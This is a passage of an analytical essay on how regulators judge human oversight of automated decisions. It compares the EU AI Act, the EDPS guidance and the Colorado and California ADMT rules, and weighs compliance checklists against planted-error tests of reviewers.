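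*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) summarises what Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires of the people overseeing a system. They should understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its outputs correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They should also be able to disregard or override an output, and to stop the system.

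The article's stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is an outcome, but its listed requirements concern what people know and are able to do. A provider could meet them without measuring how many errors reviewers catch. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak guarantee that reviewers will catch errors. In the teaching-video study, experts were warned that the system could be wrong, yet they disagreed with fewer than half of the planted scores.

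The EU has postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Judging oversight by its results

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight "effective" when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. The EDPS offers this as a working definition, not an interpretation of the law.

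By this standard, a reviewer who carefully reads every file but never improves a decision is not effective. The standard is useful to an office deciding whether to keep a review stage, but less useful for judging the reviewer, because an update that makes the software more accurate can make her oversight ineffective even though she works exactly as before.

Applying the definition also requires ground truth. In its practical advice, which is mostly procedural, the EDPS adopts the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues, including access to information and the power to override the automated decision.

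In one of its examples, Polish employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. An auditor who checked only whether advisers had the authority would have missed these obstacles to using it.

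The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system that was not. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. More time or better access to files would not necessarily have changed these priorities.

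The EDPS also suggests that an organisation should presume a system is deciding by itself when people rely heavily on its recommendations. Colorado has adopted a broader presumption, which applies even if the reviewer did not rely heavily on the output.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, passed in May 2026, replaces an earlier AI law that never took effect. From 1 January 2027, it applies to decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. BCLP's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), a law firm's guide, says that an organisation is not exempt just because a human reviews each output. The organisation is still covered if the output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

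California takes the opposite approach in regulations that take effect on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* that the regulations cover a tool only if the business uses its output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business that meets these three procedural conditions is outside the rules.

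Colorado's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main passages. The rules presume that a system's output influenced the decision if the employer looked at it before or during the decision and it ranked, scored or classified a person or made a recommendation about them.

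The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the output. The evidence can also show that she had the necessary time, expertise and authority, or that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output.

In one example from the rules, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies because she saw the scores, but she can probably rebut it if she has evidence of her own review. She cannot rebut it if she simply hires the first name on a ranked list.

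The National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* reports that under an earlier draft, from October, the presumption arose when the decision-maker saw the output and the decision matched it. An employer with a 98% agreement rate would have had to defend almost every decision because of the match. Under the adopted wording that Staney quotes, the presumption arises if the decision-maker sees the score, whether or not the decision matches it.

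The Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that people at the October hearing disagreed about cases where the software and an independent reviewer reach the same result. Some wanted the rule to depend on whether the decision-maker had relied on the output, while others supported the presumption. The adopted rules let an employer argue that its manager reached her own conclusion, but most of the evidence the rules accept concerns her working conditions.

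That evidence does not show whether the score changed the reviewer's decision. Two managers might each spend half an hour on a candidate's work samples while his low score is visible on the screen, then reject him. The first would have rejected him without the score, but the second liked his work until she saw the score. Both had time, other information and authority, so both have the same evidence against the presumption.

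An earlier proposal came closer to testing for influence. In August, Colorado's Department of Law asked for comments on two possible standards. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing*, one would let an employer rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. Such a record is counterfactual evidence, and it would show that the second manager had changed her mind. Staney does not mention it among the evidence that the adopted rules accept.

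A decision that departs from the software's output is weaker evidence of human review than it looks, because the output may still have influenced it. If software recommends a salary of $50,000 and a manager who had $70,000 in mind settles on $60,000, she has not followed the recommendation, but it may have cost the employee $10,000. Employers may also be tempted to make a few harmless departures for the record, a problem that override targets also create.

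An organisation that combines scores with a fixed formula can sometimes calculate the automated score's influence exactly. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), gives the example of an employer that weights an automated score equally with its interviewers' scores. If one candidate gets 90 from the interviewers and 50 from the software, his average is 70. A rival who gets 75 from the interviewers and 85 from the software averages 80 and gets the job, although the first candidate would have won on the interviews alone. The calculation is reliable only if the interviewers had not seen the automated scores.

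### What follows if the tool is covered

The presumption settles whether the law covers a tool, not whether the employer discriminated. If the law covers the tool, the employer must give a rejected candidate an explanation within 30 days. The candidate can also ask for a human review, which the employer must complete within 45 days of the request if commercially reasonable. AI "may not assist" in this second review, according to the passage Staney quotes. Duane Morris' *Colorado's Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* adds that the reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision.

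Keeping AI out of the second review prevents the reviewer from deferring to it, but a reviewer who knows that a colleague has already rejected the candidate may defer to the colleague instead.

Speakers at the hearing also asked whether the second review should be judged meaningful by its quality and independence or by whether it changes the result. Like an override quota, requiring a change would be a mistake because a reviewer might have to reverse a sound rejection to prove she had done her job.

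As of early December 2026, the rules were not yet final. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the attorney general must still issue a formal opinion, and the rules become final 20 days after publication. xAI is also challenging the law in court, and the attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's motion. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and organisations have 60 days to correct a violation.

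### Cheap checklists and costly tests

Regulators can check human review by going through a list. Langer and colleagues suggest what a list for the AI Act might contain: whether someone has told the overseer about the tendency to trust AI too much, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. An auditor could answer such questions in an afternoon, but an organisation could pass without its overseer ever catching an error. The list could also keep growing as regulators added details about skills, shift lengths and working conditions.

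The alternative is to test whether overseers notice and correct wrong outputs, for example by planting errors. Langer and colleagues think this is the only approach of the two that provides evidence of effectiveness. They warn that testing requires people with research training and that results from one workplace may not apply to another. An organisation might have to repeat the test whenever the software or the staff changed.

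They suggest combining a checklist with a test, using the test where the checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, as it would for a well-equipped caseworker who has stopped looking for errors. It would be safer to choose systems for testing by how much harm a missed error could do, whatever the checklist shows.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect of them. He argues that requiring it anyway makes flawed algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies shift the blame to the reviewer.

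Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it must explain why the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then examine this justification, which would need democratic approval. The agency could no longer cite an untested reviewer as a reason to deploy a system.

The EDPS also warns that organisations may put less effort into testing a system because they expect reviewers to catch its faults. It cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Many doctors had too little time or understanding of the system to challenge it confidently.

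If regulators applied Green's rule strictly, they could block systems that would improve on current practice. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study, for example, did worse than the algorithm. An agency that could not prove its judges would catch the algorithm's errors would have to keep relying on the judges' unaided decisions, which might be worse than the algorithm's. The evidence should therefore also include how well people decide now.

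### Cost and small organisations

Even procedural evidence costs money. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, told Colorado that organisations could not responsibly build the required tracking and documentation within weeks, and asked for nine to twelve months after the final rules. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. Both groups represent businesses that would bear those costs, but their complaints do not depend on whether human review works.

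Small organisations have the most difficulty. California's regulations exempt businesses below certain revenue and data-use thresholds, but Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado's law applies regardless of size. Testing is also statistically harder for small employers. One that reviews 500 applications a year would need to add about 96 planted errors to get a reasonably precise catch rate, and these would make up 16% of everything its managers saw.

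Twenty such employers could instead plant five errors each and pool the results. This would add only 1% to each employer's workload, but it would produce only a group average. The software's provider could organise the test and spread the cost among its customers, although it would have an interest in a favourable result.

Much of the expense that Langer and colleagues describe comes from more ambitious studies, such as those that compare ways of explaining an output to find out which helps reviewers most. An office that only wants to know whether its caseworkers catch obvious mistakes can start with a few dozen invented claims.

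The lack of agreed standards is harder to overcome. Nobody has settled what share of errors reviewers must catch, and the answer must depend on how much harm a missed error does and how many correct decisions reviewers wrongly change. Some errors also have no agreed definition, because the several measures of fairness in use cannot all be satisfied at once. Standards bodies are working on tests for human oversight, but Langer and colleagues expect uncertainty to persist until the standards are concrete. They worry that this uncertainty may deter small businesses from using AI.

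Checklists are also weaker without standards. Langer and colleagues point out that almost any arrangement could then count as compliant, and an organisation can always argue afterwards that its own was the best possible. Before setting a minimum standard, a regulator could require large deployers to report their catch rates and false override rates on planted errors, along with how they chose the errors. These reports would give the regulator some evidence for deciding what the minimum should be.
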